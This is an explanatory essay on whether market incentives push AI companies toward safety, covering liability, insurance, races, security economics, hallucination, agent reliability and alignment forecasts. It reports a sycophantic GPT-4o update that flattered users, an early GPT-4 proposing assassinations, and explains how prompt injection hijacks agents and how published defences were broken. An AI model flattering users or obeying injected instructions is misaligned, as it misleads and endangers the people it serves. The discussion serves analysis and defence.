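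A safety measure might cost a company $10 million and prevent $50 million of expected harm, of which $4 million would fall on the company and its customers. Even fully informed customers would pay at most $4 million for it, so the company would leave it out. Lawsuits can change that decision if they make the company pay for the other $46 million of harm.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, expect AI to cause a lot of harm to people other than its buyers. For example, courts buy software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but the defendant suffers if it is biased. Some of these harms would be hard to sue over. If people gradually stop trusting anything they read online, it will be hard to show how much of that is any one company's fault. People who aren't born yet can't sue at all over decisions that will later harm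 them.

### Harm too large to pay for

Liability is also limited because nobody can lose more than they own. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes them liable for $30,000. He also considers an electricity company with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The company may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on running it safely.

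Suppose a company has $1 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that does $10 billion of damage. A safety system that halves the chance would prevent $5 million of expected damage a year. But the company can lose only $1 billion, so the system saves it only $500,000 a year in expected liability. If the system costs $800,000 a year, the company won't buy it, even though it would prevent more than six times that much in expected damage.

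That assumes strict liability, under which the company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, a company that has taken proper care owes nothing, and Shavell shows that this gives poorer companies a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. If courts regard the safety system as proper care, the company will buy it, because doing so saves its whole expected liability of $1 million a year. It would still refuse a system that cost $2 million. Courts also have to know what proper care is, which is much harder for a new kind of AI model than for a boiler.

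Nuclear power has this problem. The owner of the Fukushima plant could not pay for the damage from the 2011 disaster, and the Japanese government took control of the company the following year. The government has since estimated the total cost at more than 20 trillion yen, or well over $100 billion.

Insurance is the obvious remedy, but the companies that need it most have the least reason to buy it. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they would not otherwise have to bear. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. The premium then makes a company face the full expected cost of its activity, and some companies will rightly decide that the activity isn't worth the risk. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) adds that such requirements may also keep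 out some small companies that ought to be in business.

Whether insured companies take more care depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer that can check for sprinklers will charge less for a building that has them. If the insurer can't tell how careful a company is, the company has less reason to be careful than if it had to pay for its own losses, and compulsory insurance makes this worse. This is a serious problem for AI because an insurer can't easily tell how well a developer has trained and tested a model.

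AI is also hard to insure because the losses may all come at once. Anderson and Moore gave this as a reason why insurance against cyberattacks grew slowly, since one flaw in a popular program can expose thousands of policyholders on the same day. Millions of people and companies similarly rely on the same few AI models. In 2025, several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. That October, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower.

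Some investors see an opportunity here. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston describes his fund's investment in the AI Underwriting Company, which is developing insurance standards for AI agents. If insurers can use such standards to identify careful developers, that will address the weakest point in the case for insurance, although the losses will be just as correlated.

### Races

A company that wants to be careful may also worry that a careless rival will develop the technology first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster.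 The parameter e measures how much teams mind losing. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

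s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1.

With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If teams mind losing only half as much, two teams are perfectly safe, but five still have a 60 percent chance of disaster. Surprisingly, if the two teams in the first case know their own capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team that knows it is weak will take larger risks to catch up.

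These percentages aren't forecasts, since the values of μ and e are invented and the model assumes that caution always slows a team down. But every team in the model suffers the full harm of a disaster and knows exactly how risky its own AI is. So a race can make companies cut corners even when none of the first three problems exists.

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, apply similar reasoning to ordinary competition between AI companies. They stress that this reasoning requires some advantage in being first, and that latecomers often do better because they can learn from the leader's mistakes. Drug companies also badly want to be first, but they don't race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulators, courts and customers, who have made unsafe drugs so expensive for their makers that no company can gain by going below a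 certain standard.

Regulation counters a race between companies by delaying them all equally, as certification does for airliners. It can also help with the other three problems, because a rule doesn't depend on what customers notice or what a company could pay in damages. But good rules are hard to write. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators would need to understand the technology in detail, and that AI companies can move to another country fairly easily. Shavell argues that regulation may lead companies to operate safely without making them pay for the harm that remains, so too many companies may still enter a dangerous business.

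### Software security

Companies have been spending heavily on computer security for decades. Ralston gives the size of the industry as $300 billion, though estimates differ a lot depending on what they include. The research firm Gartner estimated that worldwide spending tripled from about $71 billion in 2014 to $213 billion in 2025. Over the same period, the number of data breaches that the Identity Theft Resource Center counted in the United States more than quadrupled, from 783 a year to 3,322.

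This doesn't show that the money was wasted. People now do far more of their business online, criminals have become better organised, and stricter laws have forced more companies to report breaches. Without the spending, things would almost certainly be much worse. Ralston is right that security makes online business possible, and most people can shop and bank online without disaster. But people are managing the problem at growing expense, and it doesn't look close to being solved.

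Ross Anderson, who was a professor of security engineering at Cambridge, argued that incentives are at least as big an obstacle to security as technique. He wrote in *The Threat* that systems tend to fail if the person protecting them isn't the one who suffers from a failure.

His best evidence comes from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to refund the money or prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. The European banks became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, the opposite of what one would predict from their budgets.

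Later events in the United States fit his argument too. Bank cards with chips, which are much harder to copy than magnetic-stripe cards, were common in Europe by the mid-2000s, but American shops and banks were slow to adopt them. In October 2015 the card networks changed their rules to make whichever side had not upgraded, the shop or the bank, pay for fraud with copied cards. By the end of 2018, according to Visa, this fraud had fallen by 76 percent at shops that had upgraded, though some criminals had moved to online fraud, where a chip doesn't help.

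Software makers have had weaker incentives to improve security than American banks. Anderson and Moore call software a market for lemons, since buyers can't tell secure programs from insecure ones and so won't pay extra for security. Often the maker can't tell either, which goes beyond Akerlof's model. Being first to market also matters a great deal, because people want the program that everyone else uses. Anderson describes the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and thinks it is perfectly rational. Buyers therefore spend much of the $213 billion protecting software they have already bought. The direction premise fails here even though the money is spent on security, because much less of it goes to making software secure.

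Lawsuits and damage to reputation have done little to change this. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines said it had lost around $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract limited the company's liability to a few million. Delta sued anyway, but CrowdStrike kept about 97 percent of its subscription business, and its shares recovered within a few months.

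Technique matters as well, because spending more on finding bugs one at a time is a poor way to defend a large program. In another of Anderson's arguments, a program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender with 10,000 times the resources, or 10 million hours a year, will find about 10,000. That is only 1 percent of the bugs, so the defender has a 99 percent chance of missing the one the attacker found. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, which is ten times too high and understates his point.)

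Anderson mentions that a single fix, such as a better compiler, might remove a whole class of bugs. Google has since done something similar with Android. After it began writing new code in languages that prevent most memory errors, the share of Android's security flaws caused by such errors fell from 76 percent in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. Google had unusually good reasons to make the effort, because it maintains Android itself and deals with the flaws every year.

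Recent AI-assisted attacks also suggest that many victims had not used available defences. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

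This supports Anderson, but less conclusively than it seems to. Some organisations neglect good practice because someone else will bear the cost of a breach. Others are motivated to follow it but have thousands of old machines that they can't update without stopping a hospital or a factory. The finding also covers only attacks that the agency had seen. Newer flaws have no equally dependable remedy, including prompt injection, in which attackers take control of an AI agent through text it reads.

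Governments are now trying to change the incentives. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most software and connected devices to meet basic security standards and fix flaws for years after a sale. This should help with buyers' ignorance and harm to outsiders, and also with races, because a company selling in Europe won't gain by skipping the security work.

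### A fault that customers liked

Customers who get hacked at least wish they hadn't been, but some customers may prefer a sycophantic chatbot, even though its tendency to tell people what they want to hear is a fault.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It praised absurd business ideas and congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI described what had gone wrong in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

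Before the release, the model had done well on OpenAI's usual tests, and a trial with a small number of ChatGPT users suggested that they liked it. A few expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the good results and released the model despite the testers' concerns, which it later called the wrong decision.

The update added a training reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs up. OpenAI thinks this also helped cause the fault, by weakening another reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

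People began posting ridiculous examples almost immediately. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and started restoring the old version the next day. Reputation did get the fault fixed within days. But users had approved of the same model in the earlier test, and public ridicule worked because the flattery was extreme. A model that flattered people half as much might well have passed the tests and stayed in use.

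Most later research suggests that people favour flattering models. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. They then ran experiments about personal conflicts on 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. Steve Rathje and colleagues found that people discussing politics also preferred a chatbot that agreed with them to one that disagreed, and thought the agreeable one was unbiased. This comparison may exaggerate people's taste for flattery, though, because a chatbot that always argues back is itself unpleasant.

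Users may also dislike sycophancy when they can catch it. In a 2024 experiment by María Victoria Carro, people who could check a chatbot's answers trusted it less if it just went along with their beliefs. This fits the theory of credence goods. Someone can look up whether a chatbot has the date of a battle right, but not whether they were right to shout at their brother. If the chatbot wrongly takes their side, it can also harm the brother, who isn't the customer.

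Competition has made it harder for OpenAI to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which gave sycophantic answers less than 6 percent of the time in OpenAI's tests, down from 14.5 percent. So many people complained about losing GPT-4o that OpenAI quickly restored it for paying customers. Some of those who complained missed its warmth or writing style more than its flattery, and by the time OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, only about 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. But the *New York Times* reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. He cited severe competition and set a target of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

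Lawsuits may push companies to invest in safety even when buyers don't pay for it. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. In their complaints, the states say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

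If the states win, OpenAI will have to pay for some harms that its customers couldn't foresee or that fell on their families. That would partly counter the first two mechanisms, and OpenAI is rich enough that Shavell's limit probably doesn't matter for claims of this size. But courts deal best with severe harm to identifiable people. They can do little about millions of users each becoming slightly too sure of themselves, and in a free market many of those users would choose the same chatbot again.

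### Safety that pays for itself

Sometimes a company has a separate commercial reason to do what safety requires. In AI safety, an "alignment tax" is a measure that makes an AI system safer but costs its developer money. If the measure also earns the developer money within about a year, it is an "alignment windfall".

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. An early version of GPT-4, before this training was complete, would help with almost anything. Nathan Labenz, who tested it, called it "totally amoral" and said it had proposed assassinations as a way to slow down AI. The training made GPT-4 both safer and much easier to sell. Tools for understanding what happens inside a model may be another example, because they can help engineers find ordinary bugs as well as dangerous ones.

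Companies have a reason to adopt a windfall, a safety method that also improves the product, even if customers can't judge safety and courts can't make companies pay damages. Windfalls are particularly useful in a race, because a company can adopt one without falling behind its rivals. Anyone who discovers one has probably done more good than someone who discovers an equally effective method that companies have to be forced to use. However, a company that finds a windfall may keep it secret for as long as it can, which leaves its rivals' models no safer.

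Training on people's ratings is the best example but also a warning, because it makes a model do what people rate highly. The method reduced the faults that raters disliked, but in the GPT-4o update it made flattery worse because raters liked it.

Windfalls also end when more safety stops increasing profits. Ralston, whose fund depends on safety being a good investment, says that some of the most serious dangers, including misaligned AI systems that threaten human existence, are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions". A company that uses its tools to find bugs that annoy customers has little commercial reason to keep looking once customers are happy, even if the model only appears to be aligned.

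## AI faults that customers want fixed

Customers notice some AI faults very quickly. Lawyers don't want a chatbot that makes up court cases, companies don't want strangers taking control of their AI agents, and people who delegate a day's work don't want to find half of it wrong. The people harmed by these faults are mostly the ones paying for the product, and they would pay more for a version without them. The direction premise should therefore hold here if it holds anywhere in AI, so the main doubts are about the threshold and the deadline.

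### Hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it states a plausible falsehood as confidently as it would a fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the chatbot company Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". According to Nieman Lab, his post led AI experts to discuss a bet on how long it would take. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the same month that the problem would be much improved within a year and a half or two years. That August, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’* (O'Brien, 2023) reported that other experts doubted the problem would ever go away.

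Everyone could see the reward for stopping chatbots from making things up. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, whoever managed it stood to win the most promising market of the era. Yet by September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, the industry had only moderately reduced errors.

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace the fault to two stages of training. In the first, developers train a base model to imitate a huge amount of text. Base models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but a birthday can't be worked out from anything else about a person. Suppose a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once. A statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about a fifth of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would be new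 to the model. A model that imitates the text will mention such birthdays about as often as real writers do, and will nearly always get them wrong. So it should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays, even if every statement in its training text is true.

Better models avoid some other errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. But a model can't work out someone's birthday this way if the date isn't in its training data.

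A model can still avoid hallucinating by answering "I don't know". The second stage of training should teach it when to do that, and Kalai and colleagues blame the failure to do so on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of the 100 questions on a test and has a one in four chance of guessing each of the others. Guessing would raise its score from 60 to about 70, but it would also produce about 30 false statements. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

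They propose taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the level of confidence the test demands, and stating this in the question. An answer with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point. The model that guesses would then score 60 + 10 − 30 = 40, and the one that declines would still score 60.

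The same thing happens with real models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research, gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table show those results scored both ways.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini (older) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
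| Score per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score per 100 questions, one point off for each wrong answer | −4 | −51 |

With no penalty, the older model scores higher, although it made almost three times as many false statements. A penalty of 0.05 points would reverse the order. With a penalty of one point, both models score lower than a program that answers "I don't know" to everything, which would score zero.

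This resembles the trouble with proxies in drug discovery, because companies spent heavily on raising scores that partly measured how often models guessed. But the tests can't be the whole explanation, since developers can train their models with whatever scoring they like. OpenAI cut the error rate by about two thirds between these two models while the popular tests didn't change. Customers' tastes are probably another reason. The newer model declined to answer more than half of the questions, and people who want a chatbot that never makes things up may not want one that declines so often.

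How often current models hallucinate depends heavily on the definition. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave wrong answers to 26 percent of all the questions, 54 percent of those it answered, and 33 percent of those it either got wrong or declined to answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis has used the third definition, which measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined. The rate also depends on the questions. OpenAI says that some models get nearly everything right on simple tests like SimpleQA, but that no model can do so in real use, where some questions can't be answered.

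Hallucination rates have fallen sharply on AA-Omniscience, a test run by Artificial Analysis. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88 percent. A year later, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported a rate of 4.2 percent for Google's then unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon on an updated version of the test, the lowest for any model that got at least 45 percent of the questions right. If the hallucination rate is still defined the same way, Gemini 3 Pro made about 40 false statements per 100 questions and Gemini 4 Carbon makes two or three at most, although it may leave about half of the questions unanswered.

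Voss cites a public tracker that had listed 1,598 American court cases involving citations made up by AI by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One court fined attorneys more than $110,000 for submitting 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. The count could have risen without models getting worse, because more lawyers use them, some use old or cheap ones, and judges now know what to look for. If the error rate halves while use grows tenfold, errors still increase fivefold.

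Suleyman's forecast was wrong for 2025. It looks better for late 2026, at least for short factual questions when the model is willing to decline to answer. Lawyers and their clients still have to check citations, so hallucination should be graded "managed" for now. It has improved enough since 2025 that it could move up to "solved within limits" fairly soon, and the companies' spending produced much of this improvement. Someone who inferred from the spending in 2023 that the problem would be gone in two years was too optimistic about the deadline but roughly right about the direction.

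### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them. For example, a recruiter might ask an AI assistant to assess job applications, and one application might contain a sentence addressed to the assistant. The fault matters more as agents become able to send emails or make payments. Much of the harm falls on the user, so companies that sell agents have a strong reason to fix it.

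Promises to eliminate prompt injection by a particular date are harder to find than forecasts about hallucination. Optimists could instead compare it to SQL injection, an older attack on websites in which a database runs as a command something the website meant to treat as data. In 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). The agency meant this as a warning, but the comparison was also mildly reassuring, because SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and, after a decade of breaches, better tools made them rare.

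The agency has since rejected the comparison. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from December 2025, that SQL injection has a proper remedy because databases can keep commands and data apart. A programmer sends the command and the data separately, and the database never runs the data as a command, whatever it contains.

Language models have no such separation between instructions and data. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the document to be read all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Developers can label the document as a document and train the model to ignore any instructions inside it. Both measures help, but they only give the model a learned tendency to treat some text differently, which an unusual input may overcome.

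David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated". He advises companies to reduce the risk and limit the damage, and to be wary of any product that claims to stop such attacks. He thinks a company that can't tolerate the remaining risk should consider not using a language model for the task.

OpenAI came to much the same conclusion two weeks later in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which is about an agent that operates a web browser for its users. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and admitted that firm guarantees are difficult. This is stronger evidence than the same opinion from an outside critic, because OpenAI would have gained a lot commercially from announcing a solution.

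OpenAI expects to keep lowering the risk. It trained a model to look for weaknesses in the browser agent, so that OpenAI could retrain the agent before criminals found them. The model discovered kinds of attack that OpenAI's human testers had missed. More computing power should make the model better at this, so spending more leads fairly directly to progress. Attackers can also make progress by spending more, since they can use AI to search for weaknesses too.

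Newer models are much harder to hijack than older ones. In November 2025 Anthropic published results from a test by the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt at prompt injection worked 4.7 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with about 12.5 percent against the leading models of Google and OpenAI. But attackers can try repeatedly, and at least one attempt against Opus 4.5 worked 34 percent of the time when they had ten tries and 63 percent when they had a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, these figures would have been 38 and 99 percent, so the model consistently withstood some attacks. Developers have released several generations of models since then, and today's rates are probably lower.

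A low failure rate is less reassuring for attacks than for hallucination. If a model makes a false statement once in a thousand answers, a user will see one about that often. An attacker looks for the inputs that cause failures and uses them as often as possible, so users can learn little about their risk from the average failure rate on ordinary inputs. Security against a determined attacker requires either a guarantee that attacks will fail or a limit on what the attacker can gain.

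Researchers have spent more than a decade looking for such guarantees in a closely related problem. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture by altering it so slightly that people saw no difference. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples and have written thousands of papers about them. Many of the papers proposed defences, which other researchers usually broke:

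- In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. They broke six completely and a seventh in part.
- In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defences that they tried.
- In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past twelve defences for language models, most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Most of the original papers had reported success rates close to zero for attackers.

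The defences in these studies had passed their inventors' own tests, which mostly used existing attacks. The later researchers designed new attacks for each defence. A reader of the original papers would have thought several times that the problem was nearly solved.

Researchers have made some lasting progress. On a standard set of small images, the best classifiers' accuracy under attack rose from about 45 percent in 2017 to 74 percent in 2024, while the best classifiers were more than 99 percent accurate on unaltered images. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, who achieved the 74 percent, estimated that going much further just by scaling up would be impractical. This is a discouraging precedent for prompt injection, but it isn't a fair test of whether heavy spending works, because for most of that time few products depended on a solution and the researchers were mainly academics with modest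 budgets. The market for AI agents gives companies a much stronger reason to pay for a solution than they had in 2017.

The most promising way to guarantee security is to restrict the system around the model instead of perfecting the model. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built an agent in which an ordinary program controls how data from outside can be used. It completed 77 percent of a standard set of tasks with provable security against the attacks it was designed for, while an unprotected agent completed 84 percent. David C recommends such safeguards and passes on the rule that while a model is reading somebody's text, it should have no more privileges than that person.

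This rule is sound, but it forbids much of what customers want agents to do, such as reading a stranger's email and acting on it. Companies that accept limits on an agent's powers can keep the risk of prompt injection tolerable, much as Waymo limits its risk by keeping its cars out of floods. The problem is still unsolved for agents that have broad powers and read whatever they come across, which many companies hope to sell.

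### Agents on long tasks

Customers also want agents that can finish long tasks without help. In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The obvious obstacle is that small errors add up. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, and one wrong step ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability

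rⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each row adds one of Karpathy's nines, and each extra nine lets the agent take on tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Improving per-step reliability from 99 to 99.9 percent is hard to notice in a short conversation, but over 100 steps it turns an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. So companies can see little benefit from better reliability for a while and then a great deal.

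The formula underestimates agents that can find their own mistakes. An agent that makes an error in 1 percent of steps but fixes nine out of ten of those errors does as well as one that gets 99.9 percent of steps right. Agents are best at finding and fixing their mistakes when something else checks their work, such as a proof checker or a good set of software tests. On a vague task, an agent may build the rest of its work on a mistake.

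The research organisation METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that agents can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. For OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, it was around 110 minutes. In February 2026 METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an eightfold increase in ten months, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 6 to 98 hours.

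The best models' capabilities have since become even harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One difficulty is that somebody has to write tasks that take a skilled person days or weeks, and then pay skilled people to do them.

Most customers need a model to succeed more than half the time, and horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate and only 27 minutes at 80 percent. If the chance of failure had been the same in every minute of work, the 80 percent horizon would have been about an hour and a half. The shorter actual horizon suggests that length is only part of what makes a task difficult, since the model failed some fairly short tasks and completed some much longer ones.

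Companies' own records give a better idea of how agents do on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents completed tasks from its researchers without human help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains for seven months. The simple formula predicts that agents that complete 46 percent of tasks of a certain length will complete 0.46², or 21 percent, of tasks twice as long, but OpenAI found that they completed 35 percent. The kind of task made a bigger difference than the length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

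*OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. This could bias the comparison in either direction, because the success rate rises if researchers stop assigning tasks that agents do badly and falls if they come to trust agents with harder work.

Progress also looks faster when measured by success rates than by failure rates. On the shorter tasks, the success rate doubled, but the failure rate fell by less than a third, from 77 to 54 percent. If it kept falling at the same proportional rate, agents would fail at 10 percent of these tasks in a little under three years and at 1 percent in about six and a half. Two data points are a very weak basis for a forecast, and progress may speed up as agents do more of the research themselves. But a doubled success rate doesn't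 mean that agents are close to the 99 percent reliability some customers need.

Many customers don't need AI agents to be fully reliable. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices. In a survey that EconoTimes describes, the median researcher would have given up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents. An agent that fails half the time is still very useful to someone who can recognise a failure and try again cheaply. People also rescue many tasks partway through. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene at least once.

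Agents will need less rescuing if models stop making occasional mistakes on easy tasks. Google DeepMind tested for such mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which put 544 simple questions to 18 models several times each, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were arranged in groups of four similar ones. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of questions right on a single try, but they averaged 85.8 percent when a group counted only if a model got all four questions right on every try. GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4 percent, and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon came third, according to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

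The exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues based it on questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved interpreting images, which many agents seldom need to do. Still, each of the five best models could answer at least one question in every group if it had several tries, so they mostly lacked consistency. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

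For now, people manage agents' mistakes on long tasks by checking the output and redoing what is wrong. Spending has a better chance of reaching most customers' threshold for this fault than for the other two. The mistakes are mostly accidents rather than the work of an attacker, so a low enough failure rate would be acceptable, as it is for jet engines. Many long tasks also have a quick test of success that developers can use for training. Such tests are less available for writing a strategy or running a department, where it may take a year to find out that a decision was wrong.

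## Alignment problems left to the market

In his 2020 essay *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, forecast how neglected ten areas of AI safety research would be in 2030. He expected companies to take care of some of them. For example, he thought robustness, which here means continuing to work when conditions change, was unlikely ever to be neglected, because "myopic commercial incentives" gave companies a strong reason to improve it. Companies need robustness before they can sell AI products at all.

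### Critch's forecasts so far

Critch's neglect scores measure how far an area's technical progress falls short of what he thinks it needs, so an area that gets a lot of attention can still get a high score. He gave robustness a score of 1 out of 10 for 2030, predicting that progress would be almost adequate by then because companies had a strong incentive to work on it. This is the argument from spending, made as a prediction that people can check.

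| Research area | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast for 2030 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 1 | Much better, but rare situations still cause failures |
| Preference learning (working out what people want) | 1 | 0 | Very good at what people like, less good at what they would endorse on reflection |
| Interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) | 6 | 2 | Useful in safety testing, but far from complete |
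| Avoiding side effects | 5 | 4 | Still a problem, as tests of Claude Mythos 5 showed |

If neglect had fallen steadily since 2020, robustness would now score about 1.8 and interpretability about 3.6. The robustness score looks too optimistic. Companies have worked hard on robustness, as Critch expected, but Waymo's cars still drove into floods this year and prompt injection has no dependable remedy. Critch was thinking more of changing conditions than of deliberate attacks, so prompt injection is weaker evidence against him.

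His forecast for preference learning relied on advertisers, who have always needed to know what people want. The forecast has probably already come true by an advertiser's standard. But that standard doesn't rule out sycophancy, since the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was also good at giving people what they liked.

Critch expected interpretability to improve because companies would need it to develop products faster. Companies such as Goodfire now sell interpretability tools, and Anthropic uses them to test its models, so he was right about the direction. He was less hopeful about side effects, because courts struggle to deal with harm that several parties cause together.

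Critch didn't find the commercial incentives very reassuring. He gave robustness and preference learning only 1 out of 10 for how much they would help prevent a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. He argued that progress on alignment mostly lets companies deploy powerful AI sooner, which leaves governments less time to agree on rules. For example, if a company will release an agent as soon as it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, better research brings the release forward, but the released agent still fails on about 1 in 1,000.

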